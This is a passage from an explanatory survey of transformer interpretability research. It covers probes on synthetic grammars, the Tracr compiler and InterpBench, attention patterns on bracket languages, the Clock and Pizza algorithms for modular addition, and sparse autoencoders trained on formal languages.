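| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70M) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison because they have the same design. Between them, sparsity raises the share of weights that pass the strictest test from 1.5% to 9.6%. The last row gives reason for caution about ordinary models like BERT: 12% of the weights seemed to have a simple description, but almost none of those descriptions held up reliably on other text of the same kind. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights lack a short rule that passes the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested only weights in the feed-forward networks,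 so the figures for attention heads could be higher or lower.

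## What can be learned about a network when the rules of its training language are known?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no reliable rule for most weights, even in their most interpretable model. In contrast, researchers know the hidden structure of every string from Allen-Zhu and Li's invented grammars and a standard method for finding that structure, so they can look for both inside a network.

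### Context-free grammars

A context-free grammar produces strings by replacing symbols step by step. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) defines it by four parts: terminals, which are the symbols that appear in finished strings; nonterminals, which stand for phrases; rules, which each replace one nonterminal with a sequence of symbols; and a start symbol, which is one of the nonterminals. The grammar is "context-free" because a rule applies to its nonterminal regardless of the symbols on either side.

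Here is a tiny grammar with the start symbol S and the terminals 1 and 2:

- S → A B or B A
- A → 1 2 or 2 1 1
- B → 2 1 or 1 2 2

Replacing S with A B, then A with 1 2 and B with 2 1, produces the string 1221. Choosing S → B A, B → 1 2 2 and A → 1 2 produces 12212. The grammar has eight strings in all.

The strings 1221 and 12212 begin with the same four symbols, but the first divides into 12 and 21, and the second into 122 and 12. Someone who has read only 122 can't tell whether the first phrase ended after the second symbol or the third, a local ambiguity that only later symbols resolve.

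In a long string, trying every possible division would take far too long. Dynamic programming finds the answer for short stretches first, stores it, and reuses it for longer ones. For 1221, it works like this:

1. Among the stretches of two symbols, 12 can be an A and 21 can be a B, but 22 can't be anything.
2. Among the stretches of three, 122 can be a B and 221 can't be anything.
3. For the whole string, a cut after the second symbol leaves an A and a B, which the rule S → A B allows. A cut after the third leaves a B and a single 1, which no rule produces.

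The string is therefore valid, and its phrases are 12 and 21. The B over the first three symbols is a correct entry in the table but is not part of the final tree.

In general, let $\mathrm{DP}(i, j, a)$ be true if the symbols from position $i+1$ to position $j$ can come from the nonterminal $a$. For a rule $a \to b\,c$, the table follows the pattern

$$\mathrm{DP}(k, i, b) \wedge \mathrm{DP}(i, j, c) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{DP}(k, j, a)$$

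The work grows with the cube of the string's length, which is manageable even for hundreds of symbols.

### Training GPT-2 on a hard grammar

Allen-Zhu and Li built their main grammars with seven levels. The root, at level 1, expands into two or three symbols of level 2, each of these expands into two or three symbols of level 3, and so on down to the visible symbols at level 7. The longest possible string therefore has $3^6 = 729$ symbols. Five of the seven grammars have only three symbols on each level below the root, so the same short sequences recur under different parents. In the hardest grammar, every hidden symbol has three or four rules and half of the strings are longer than 247 symbols. The researchers estimate that a person who knows the rules might need scratch paper and half an hour to check one string.

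The networks had the design of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads like BERT-base but processes text only from left to right. Each was trained on 4.9 billion symbols, with almost no chance of the same string appearing twice.

The networks differed in how attention works. Standard GPT-2 learns a vector for each absolute position. In a second version, attention depends on content and on the distance between two tokens. In two deliberately weak versions, attention doesn't depend on content. In one, the weights depend only on distance. In the other, they are fixed in advance, and each of the eight heads in a layer averages evenly over a different number of recent tokens, from 1, 3 and 7 up to 255.

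All of them learned the grammars well. Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, they could usually complete it without breaking a rule. The table below shows the results for the hardest grammar. The divergence measures how far a network's probabilities for the next symbol are from the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match. The other columns show how accurately a probe could identify the hidden symbol above each visible one.

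| Network | Divergence | Level 6 (%) | Level 5 (%) | Level 4 (%) | Level 3 (%) | Level 2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard GPT-2 | 0.00455 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| Content and distance | 0.00043 | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| Distance only | 0.00093 | 100 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Fixed, even weights | 0.00112 | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
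| DeBERTa | – | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | – | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

### Recovering the hidden symbols

For the string 1221 in the tiny grammar, a perfect probe would output A, A, B, B. The probe is linear and can combine the last-layer vectors from all positions, but it weights them only by position, regardless of the string's content. The high scores are impressive because the networks never saw a hidden symbol during training, but less so near the root, where a probe scores 68.6% even on an untrained network.

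At the end of a phrase, the probe needs only the vector there or right next to it. One would expect this from a network that reads left to right, since it has not seen the whole phrase until the last symbol. The probe could also read the lower levels earlier in training. After 2,500 steps, it could read level 6 from standard GPT-2 with 99.5% accuracy but level 3 with only 59.9%. Accuracy on level 3 then rose slowly to about 88%.

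DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT that learns by predicting hidden tokens, did worse at the top of the tree, scoring only nine points above the untrained network at level 2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can usually predict a hidden symbol from the 20 or so symbols around it, so it has little need for the structure of the whole string. They also found that DeBERTa does not store the upper levels at the ends of phrases. This is weaker evidence, because a model that sees both sides of a phrase gains no particular advantage from storing information at its end.

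DeBERTa's difficulty is also limited to the two hardest of the five grammars. On the other three, the probe reached at least 99% at every level. So the result shows only that BERT's kind of training is less effective when deep structure is very hard to find, not that it prevents a model from learning such structure. In English, 20 words on either side often cover the whole sentence.

### Attention between the ends of phrases

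The weights in these networks depend mostly on distance, with some heads preferring near tokens and others distant ones. To see what else mattered, Allen-Zhu and Li took each weight $A_{j \to i}$ from position $j$ to an earlier position $i$ and subtracted the average weight that the same head gives at the same distance:

$$B_{j \to i} = A_{j \to i} - \overline{A}_{\,j-i}$$

This control is stricter than the positional baseline in the BERT studies because it removes a head's preference for every distance, not just the single best one.

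In what remained, tokens attended more than usual to the ends of phrases. The effect was strongest when the attending token also ended a phrase, and it favoured the nearest phrase end on each level. The extra attention from other tokens was much lower just one position before or after a phrase end.

Dynamic programming would need such links. In 1221, the information that 12 is an A is at position 2, and the information that 21 is a B is at position 4. To combine them into an S, the network has to move the first piece to position 4, which a head that attends from one phrase end to the previous one can do. Predicting the next symbol takes a second table, which records what may follow each prefix, and filling it requires similar links. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that the networks "largely mimic" dynamic programming. They did not try to identify the exact version, because the same table can be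 filled in a vast number of orders.

### Is it really dynamic programming?

Later work sometimes states the conclusion more strongly than the evidence supports. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), for example, cites their paper among those showing that transformers "approximately implement" the inside algorithm, a form of dynamic programming that stores probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

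The probes looked only for symbols on the correct tree, so any procedure that ends up with that tree would pass, including one that never fills in a table. Dynamic programming differs because it also produces entries that turn out to be useless, such as the B over 122 in the string 1221. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that such entries exist and that a correct parse does not need all of them. But finding them in the network's vectors would be much better evidence that the network keeps several possibilities open, as dynamic programming does.

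The version with fixed, even weights is a more serious problem for the evidence from attention. None of its heads can attend selectively to the end of a phrase, yet on the hardest grammar the probe recovers the hidden symbols from it at least as well as from standard GPT-2. Its divergence is also lower than standard GPT-2's on all seven grammars. Evidently a network doesn't need attention between phrase ends to represent this kind of grammar, and the feed-forward networks can do much of the computation.

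The comparison is not entirely fair to standard GPT-2, because the version with fixed weights has longer vectors (1,024 numbers instead of 768) and absolute positions seem poorly suited to these grammars. The version that can use both content and distance has the lowest divergence on the hardest grammar, less than half that of the distance-only version. Attention that responds to content is therefore useful, as Allen-Zhu and Li argue. But they did not remove the links between phrase ends from a trained network to see whether it then made the errors that a broken table would cause.

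The choice of grammars also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted "the cleanest interpretability result", so they gave each level its own symbols and placed every visible symbol six steps below the root. They also tried grammars with uneven trees. In two such families, a string could have several correct trees, so a probe had no single right answer. For a third family, they kept generating grammars until they found some whose sample strings each had only one correct tree, and the probes worked well again. They trained each network only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with the random seed.

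Networks trained only on correct strings can do poorly when their input contains errors. When the researchers replaced about 15% of the symbols in a prefix at random, one such network completed it properly only about 30% of the time. Adding errors to a tenth of the training strings raised this rate to between 60% and 82%, depending on the type of error.

Jerad and colleagues explain that, under standard conjectures, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't recognise every context-free language. They prove that it could if it repeated some layers a number of times proportional to $\log N$, for a string of length $N$, and had on the order of $N^6$ blank symbols as working space. For a string of 300 symbols, $N^6$ is about 700 trillion. If each string has at most one parse tree, on the order of $N^3$ blanks are enough, but the layers must repeat more often.

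GPT-2 has neither repeated layers nor blanks, so it can't run a fully general parser. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's results, because the limit concerns strings of unbounded length and their strings have at most 729 symbols. For grammars of limited depth, *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a transformer whose heads gather the parts of each phrase layer by layer, much as Allen-Zhu and Li describe. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

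### Predicting what a network learns, and when

Researchers who know the grammar can also calculate how well a network should perform if it has a given piece of knowledge. Parley (2026) did this in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, using a smaller grammar with eight symbols per level and three levels of rules. The network had to predict the last token of a string.

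At first, a network might use only the two tokens before the gap. The last three tokens may form one phrase, or the last two may form a phrase that follows an unrelated token. A network that can't tell which has a calculated loss of about 1.21, or a typical probability of 30% for the right token. If it can tell that all three belong together, the loss falls to about 0.69, or 50%. In GPT-2-style networks, the loss levelled off near 1.21 and then fell to about 0.69. Around that time, probes began to read the hidden symbol of the preceding phrase, which is needed to tell the two cases apart.

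This is better evidence than resemblance alone, because the calculation could have turned out wrong. Parley also compared two kinds of training data. When every string had the same tree shape, a three-layer network completed one stage of the prediction in each layer. *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) similarly reports attention maps compatible with belief propagation, the standard algorithm for data with a fixed tree shape.

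When the tree's shape varied, the hidden symbols became readable around the middle of the network, and the later layers refined the prediction. This resembles the inside-outside algorithm, which first builds up from short stretches to long ones and then works back down to each token, discarding partial parses that don't fit the rest of the string. The experiment makes a two-pass method more plausible, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because any method that always gives the correct probabilities has the same loss, and these probes too looked only for symbols on the correct tree.

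### Where is the difficulty of English?

The English grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li rejected as too easy had 156 rules, all of which occurred at least 50 times in the treebank. After training on this grammar, a network with 135,000 parameters, two layers and four heads per layer generated grammatical strings about 95% of the time. A network with 1.3 million parameters did so 99% of the time. BERT-base has about 800 times as many parameters as the smaller network.

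The result does not show that English syntax needs only 135,000 parameters, because the grammar omits rare constructions and its terminals are word classes such as "plural noun" rather than words. The network also only had to produce sequences that the grammar allows, which is much easier than finding the intended structure of a given sentence. In Parley's example, "I saw him with the binoculars", either person could have the binoculars. Both trees are grammatical, so only the situation can show which one is intended.

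The result suggests that the common patterns of phrase structure account for little of what makes English hard. A model must also learn which classes each word belongs to and which words go together, and know enough about the world to choose between possible trees. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the learning of word classes by replacing each terminal of an invented grammar with a set of words. The networks placed words of the same class close together in their starting vectors. With 300 words, they usually had no difficulty. With 90 words, many belonging to several classes, as "run" does in English, standard GPT-2 was right only 70% to 75% of the time, while the version that uses content and distance reached at least 92%.

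This also limits what we can learn about BERT from their experiments. In the treebank grammar, neighbouring word classes are often enough on their own to determine the structure. For instance, an adverb followed by an adjective must belong to an adjective phrase. A network that learns such a language has little need for dynamic programming. The hard grammars show what a transformer can learn to do when local clues are not enough, but BERT may rarely have had to do this.

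### Known rules, unknown method

A network trained on the output of a known program may learn a different method from the program's, as the networks trained on modular addition did. In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) trained transformers on conversations with ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that follows simple templates. If the user writes "It seems like you hate me", ELIZA copies "hate" into a stock reply and answers "What makes you think I hate you?"

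The researchers worked out two ways a transformer could copy longer passages. It could count positions, which works for any text, or it could find an earlier occurrence of the same words and copy what came next, which fails if those words occur more than once. The networks were less accurate on passages with many repetitions, so they apparently relied on the second method, although the first is more precise. As with renamed amino acids, the informative cases were those in which the candidate methods gave different results.

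Networks may also fail to learn the hierarchy at all. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, cite evidence that transformers don't consistently learn a hierarchical explanation over a simpler one that also fits the data. To know a network's algorithm for certain, a researcher has to build it into the network.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

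*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that takes a program written in RASP, a small programming language designed to match what transformers can do, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs that program. RASP has two main kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward network does, and the other selects positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

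One Tracr program calculates, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the first step marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second step averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the first step into a feed-forward network and the second into an attention head.

The compiler first lists the program's operations, how they depend on each other, and the values each can produce. It then translates each operation into a block, assigns the blocks to layers, gives each variable its own entries in the vectors, and finally fills in the weight matrices. The compiled program uses vectors of 14 numbers: 12 describe the input, and the other two hold the mark for "x" and the final fraction.

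The head in this network attends equally to every token so far, whatever the letters are. Its attention pattern therefore doesn't show that it counts "x" rather than "a".

Compiled networks are useful for checking interpretations because their workings are known, but they differ greatly from trained networks. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the vectors. Compression removed unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that it leaves unused components empty. A method for finding circuits might do well on such a network just because the network contains little else.

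### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained ordinary-looking networks to carry out a known program in specified places. They assigned each step of the program to a head or a feed-forward network, left some heads without a step, and trained the whole network with swaps, which replace a component's output on one input with its output on another. Suppose the program computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x", and one component should mark each "x". The network reads "xx", but the component's marks are taken from a run on "ax", so they are 0, 1 instead of 1, 1. The program's answer after the same swap is 0, 1/2, and training pushes the network towards that answer.

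An unassigned component could still influence the output, so Gupta and colleagues developed a stricter version in which training also swaps the values of unassigned components and penalises any change in the output. They built 86 such networks, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. In the one network they compared in detail, the weights were distributed similarly to those of an ordinary trained network.

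They then used 16 of the networks to test methods that search for circuits automatically. The best-known one, ACDC, works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal makes little difference. The other methods estimate the importance of all connections from gradients, or learn which parts to switch off. They scored each method on how well it separated true connections from false ones. The table compares ACDC with the others. The second column shows the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, counting ties as half.

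| Method compared with ACDC | ACDC scores higher (%) | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradients | 91 | 0.00006 |
| Learned switches on whole components | 74 | 0.0004 |
| Gradients averaged over several steps | 56 | 0.099 |
| Learned switches on single connections | 54 | 0.028 |

ACDC is clearly better than the first two methods. It is hard to distinguish from the other two, since a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence when comparing ten pairs of methods. An earlier evaluation, which relied mainly on circuits found by hand, detected no clear difference between ACDC and learned switches on whole components.

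Circuits that researchers identify by hand can be poor standards for checking interpretability methods. Gupta and colleagues tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Swapping the values of a component in the circuit changed the output in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. Some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. Swapping the values of the first feed-forward network, which the original study had not examined, changed the output in 99.9% of cases.

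The ranking may still depend on how InterpBench's networks were trained. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the swaps worked perfectly, and this would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The gap between these methods and the others might be narrower in ordinary networks.

The known circuits, which serve as the answer key, are also open to doubt. In the network that calculates the fraction of "x", the researchers froze everything outside the known circuit at its average value. None of the network's answers was then within 0.05 of the correct one, and 84% were within 0.25, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. The networks for classification tasks did better, with accuracies from 63% to 100%. Setting some single components outside the circuit to zero also affected the output. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be "entirely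 true", though they note that zeroing is an unreliable test and that freezing many components at once can disrupt any network.

InterpBench is better at identifying bad interpretability methods than at confirming good ones. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on its small networks will not give faithful results on large ones. But each network performs only one task, so a good score doesn't show how well a method would work on a head like BERT's 4-10, which may have several functions.

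## Does simple data make attention patterns easy to read?

Gupta and colleagues knew where the circuits in their networks were because they had trained the networks around them. When a network is trained without a preset circuit, its designers know only the data. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used strings of brackets to test whether simple data leads to simple attention patterns. Their networks predicted brackets almost perfectly, but the attention patterns varied widely, and most did not show the obvious way to match brackets.

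### Balanced brackets

A Dyck language consists of strings in which brackets of one or more types open and close in the right order. With round and square brackets, "[()]" belongs to the language, but "([)]" does not, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. Dyck languages are context-free, and a simple program can process them with a stack, a list that gives access only to its latest entry. The program adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it when it reads the matching closing bracket. The number of brackets on the stack is the depth.

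The type of a closing bracket depends only on the last unmatched opening bracket. In "[()", the last unmatched opening bracket is "[", so the next closing bracket has to be "]". An attention head could track this by attending from the current token to the last unmatched opening bracket, which Wen and colleagues call a stack-like pattern. This was reasonable to expect, because earlier researchers had seen the pattern in trained networks and had worked out weights that produce it. Friedman and colleagues also found such a head in their bracket networks.

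### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues first asked which attention patterns are possible in a network that predicts brackets perfectly. They analysed a two-layer transformer that reads from left to right, and assumed that the first layer's output for each bracket depends only on that bracket's type and depth. The attention head in the second layer then has to gather the information needed for the prediction.

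A matched pair such as "()" never changes which bracket has to close next, so the contributions of its two brackets should cancel out. Let *o* be an opening bracket and *c* its partner, and let *x* and *y* be any two closing brackets that leave at least one bracket open. With *q* for queries and *k* for keys, the balance condition is

$$q_x \cdot k_o - q_x \cdot k_c = q_y \cdot k_o - q_y \cdot k_c$$

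The gap between the attention scores of two matching brackets must be the same whichever closing bracket attends to them. The softmax turns this fixed gap into a fixed ratio between their weights. If "(" always gets twice the weight of ")", the pair cancels out when the transformed vector of ")" is twice as long as that of "(" and points the opposite way.

The proof that a perfect network must meet this condition works by inserting matched pairs. Suppose that each pair leaves a contribution $u$ that isn't zero. Take a string with an open bracket, let $v$ be the sum of its contributions, and insert $\beta$ pairs. The network rescales the head's output to a length of 1, which gives

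$$\frac{v + \beta u}{\lVert v + \beta u \rVert}$$

Only $v$ contains information about the open bracket, but it matters less as $\beta$ grows. For example, let $v$ be (1, 0) if the open bracket is round and (0, 1) if it is square, and let $u$ be (0.1, 0.1). After 1,000 pairs the sums are (101, 100) and (100, 101), which point in almost the same direction. With enough pairs, the network would make nearly the same prediction for both strings, and at least one would be wrong. So $u$ must be zero. The two contributions can cancel every time only if the ratio between the weights is fixed, because the lengths of the transformed vectors don't depend on which token attends.

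Real networks train on strings of limited length and never become perfect. For strings of $N$ tokens, Wen and colleagues prove a weaker version, in which the leftover from a pair is at most on the order of $1/N$ of the contribution from a short reference string. But with two types of bracket, an even chance of opening or closing, and 33 tokens, the proof requires an error on the order of $10^{-40}$, far below what ordinary training achieves.

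### Equal weights can solve the task

Many different attention patterns satisfy the balance condition. A head that gives every token the same weight meets it because all the scores are equal and both sides of the equation are zero. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with equal attention weights in both layers can handle Dyck strings of any length and limited depth.

The trick is to give each combination of type and depth its own direction in the value vectors. For the string "[(()", the tokens then contribute as follows:

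| Token | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| [ | +1 for "square, depth 1" |
| ( | +1 for "round, depth 2" |
| ( | +1 for "round, depth 3" |
| ) | −1 for "round, depth 3" |

The last two cancel out, leaving a square bracket at depth 1 and a round one at depth 2. Two brackets are still open, so the feed-forward network looks up the type at depth 2 and predicts ")" as the next closing bracket. The attention pattern would be the same for any other string of this length.

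The first layer can also find the depth with equal weights, by subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones. It needs a special token at the start, because without it "(" and "((" have the same average. With the token, opening brackets make up 1/2 of the first string and 2/3 of the second.

In such a network, the feed-forward part does most of the computation. In the proof, that part has six layers, whereas a standard transformer has two in each block. But Wen and colleagues also trained networks with fixed, equal attention weights, and these networks reached more than 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li got a similar result with fixed attention weights on much harder grammars.

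### What trained networks do

Training might still favour the stack-like pattern over the alternatives. To find out, Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket, nested at most four deep. Every network predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, while choosing between the two at random would be right half the time.

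Most of the patterns in the second layer were not stack-like. They changed with the random seed, with the learning rate, and with whether the network received information about positions. Wen and colleagues support this with plotted examples rather than a count of stack-like heads, but they did measure how much the patterns differ. For two patterns $A$ and $B$ on the same string, they added up the squared differences between the weights:

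$$\sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - B_{ij})^2$$

The table gives averages over pairs of networks that differ only in their seeds. The first three rows use the string "]](((())))", and the last two use random strings of 19 brackets and a slightly modified design.

| Network | Layer measured | Average difference | Random patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two layers, with positions | 2 | 2.20 | 2.85 |
| Two layers, without positions | 2 | 2.27 | 2.85 |
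| First layer fixed to give type and depth | 2 | 0.24 | 2.85 |
| Two layers, modified | 2 | 7.72 | 3.33 |
| Three layers, modified | 3 | 24.06 | 3.33 |

Trained patterns can differ more than random ones because random weights are usually spread out, which makes any two random patterns fairly similar. Two heads that each put all their weight on a single token, but on different tokens, differ by 2 for every token they update.

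The third row is an exception. When the researchers fixed the first layer, networks with different seeds learned nearly the same pattern, which suggests that much of the variation comes from the first layer. The shared pattern wasn't necessarily readable, though. Other ways of encoding type and depth led to other patterns, most of them not stack-like. The fixed first layer even rules out the expected pattern for some strings. In "[][()", the last unmatched bracket is the second "[", but the first "[" has the same type and depth, so the head has to give both the same weight.

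The proof about equal weights shows that a perfect solution can be just as unreadable as an imperfect one. Still, the unreadable patterns in the trained networks may come from a failure to fully learn the task. These networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training, and Wen and colleagues infer that they had not found the correct parsing algorithm.

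Wen and colleagues used the balance condition to improve the networks. Putting a few complete, nested pairs in front of a string should not change any later prediction, so they added a penalty for such changes to the training objective. The penalty made the networks more balanced and more accurate on long strings. Among networks trained without it, the more balanced ones also tended to be more accurate on long strings when measured on complete strings. This correlation disappeared on incomplete strings, although the penalty still helped.

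### Looking at one component at a time

Wen and colleagues call a method "myopic" if it examines individual components, such as one attention pattern or one weight matrix. Another of their theorems, about weight matrices, shows that setting some weights to zero in a large transformer with entirely random weights can, with high probability, make it closely approximate any given smaller transformer. The theorem assumes that the large transformer has four times as many layers and is somewhat wider. Half of its layers compute the approximation, and the rest pass their input on unchanged.

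The idle layers can be anywhere in the network, so for any matrix in the large transformer, there are two ways of deleting weights that leave the matrix identical in both networks but make the networks compute different functions. One network might match brackets while the other copies its input, and nobody could tell which was which from that matrix alone. The theorem shows that a single matrix need not reveal what a network does. It doesn't show that this happens in trained networks, since ordinary training doesn't work by deleting random weights. Someone who compared several matrices might also be able to tell the networks apart.

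Patterns that look meaningful can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to copy strings of brackets, and it reached more than 96% accuracy. In one layer the head attended to closing brackets, a pattern that is easy to describe but irrelevant to copying. Each token's vector already identifies the token to be copied and can pass from layer to layer without attention.

Most of these experiments used networks with two layers, and all of them used brackets. The theorems show that certain solutions exist, not that training will find them. Wen and colleagues argue that larger networks can only have more solutions, since extra layers can pass their input on unchanged, but training might still find only a few of them. Friedman and colleagues' networks, for example, learned the stack-like pattern, perhaps because their data had 20 types of bracket and ten levels of nesting.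 For such data, the solution with equal weights would need 200 separate directions, compared with eight for Wen and colleagues' data.

### Addition on a clock

Wen and colleagues note that their results do not contradict research that reverse-engineers a whole network. A well-known example of such research concerns modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

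In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four heads to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised these pairs but took about 10,000 passes over the data to give correct answers for the others. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, with angles measured from 12, the sum 10 + 3 works like this:

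1. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. The number 3 is at 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1.
2. The cosine of the combined angle is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and its sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These belong to 30°, the position of 1.
3. Each possible answer gets a score, the cosine of the angle between it and this result. The score is 1 for the answer 1, 0.87 for its neighbours 12 and 2, and −1 for 7.

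With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart and the runner-up would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues gave several kinds of evidence for this account. A formula built from the five circles explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, and replacing the outputs with the formula's values lowered the error. Performance fell to chance when they removed the five circles from the network, and improved slightly when they removed all the other circles instead.

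The explanation also let the researchers follow the algorithm through training. They measured the network's error when it could use only the five circles, and found that the algorithm formed gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such research, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated these measures most completely.

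A single attention pattern would not have shown any of this. The input is two numbers and an equals sign, so for any one sum, a head has only three attention weights from the equals sign. The researchers saw the structure only when they plotted one of these weights for all pairs of numbers and found that it rises and falls in regular waves. They also had to study the rest of the network to work out what the waves were for.

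### One algorithm or two?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can apparently add in another way. They called the method above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza also puts the two numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. The table shows some midpoints on a 12-hour clock.

| Numbers | Sum (mod 12) | Midpoint | Direction from the centre |
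| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | (0.25, 0.07) | 15° |
| 12 and 1 | 1 | (0.93, 0.25) | 15° |
| 8 and 5 | 1 | (−0.68, −0.18) | 195° |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | (0, 0) | none |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | (0, 0) | none |

The directions 15° and 195° lie on one line through the centre, so every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on that line. Every other sum has its own line, and the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, like finding the right slice of a pizza. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. Using several circles solves this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

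A network using the Pizza method should be less confident the closer the two numbers are to being opposite each other, but with the Clock method the distance shouldn't matter. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. When they fixed all attention weights at the same value, confidence did depend on distance. With only one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, distance mattered much less.

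They then trained many networks with settings between these two extremes. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock, and those with wider layers tended to learn the Pizza. But only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

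The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods are versions of one strategy. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and together the groups leave only one. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The sets in a neural network are less exact, since they contain numbers that are close together on a circle rather than numbers with the same remainder.

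Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further, concluding that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They took trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and analysed all the neurons belonging to one circle together. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of the Pizza.

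The two networks still differ in how much their final confidence depends on distance, so the disagreement is partly about how different two procedures must be to count as two algorithms. It also affects the account by Nanda and colleagues, because if the first neurons receive midpoints, attention has not yet combined the angles. Researchers had the complete data, every weight and several kinds of supporting evidence, but were still revising the explanation almost three years later.

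Even a network trained on a much smaller task can have more than one valid explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The networks were small enough to test every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

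Méloux and colleagues also used swaps like those of Gupta and colleagues to test whether a network responds as it would if it were running a proposed algorithm. Different algorithms passed this test with perfect scores on the same network. This is a more serious problem than varied attention patterns, because such swaps are among the strictest tests available. Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if the goal is only to predict or control a network, since they could all work equally well for that.

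### Readable features that change nothing

If attention patterns are hard to read, researchers can look for readable features in the vectors instead. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a list of features, most of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the vector. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on two-layer transformers that had each learned one of three artificial languages: brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions, or simple English sentences. The transformers produced valid strings more than 99% of the time.

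Many of the features were easy to interpret. One bracket feature was active only above a certain depth, and others matched opening brackets with their closing brackets. In the arithmetic language, where an operator comes before its operands, one feature was active exactly when a single expression was missing, as in "+ 3". The English features included one for adjectives.

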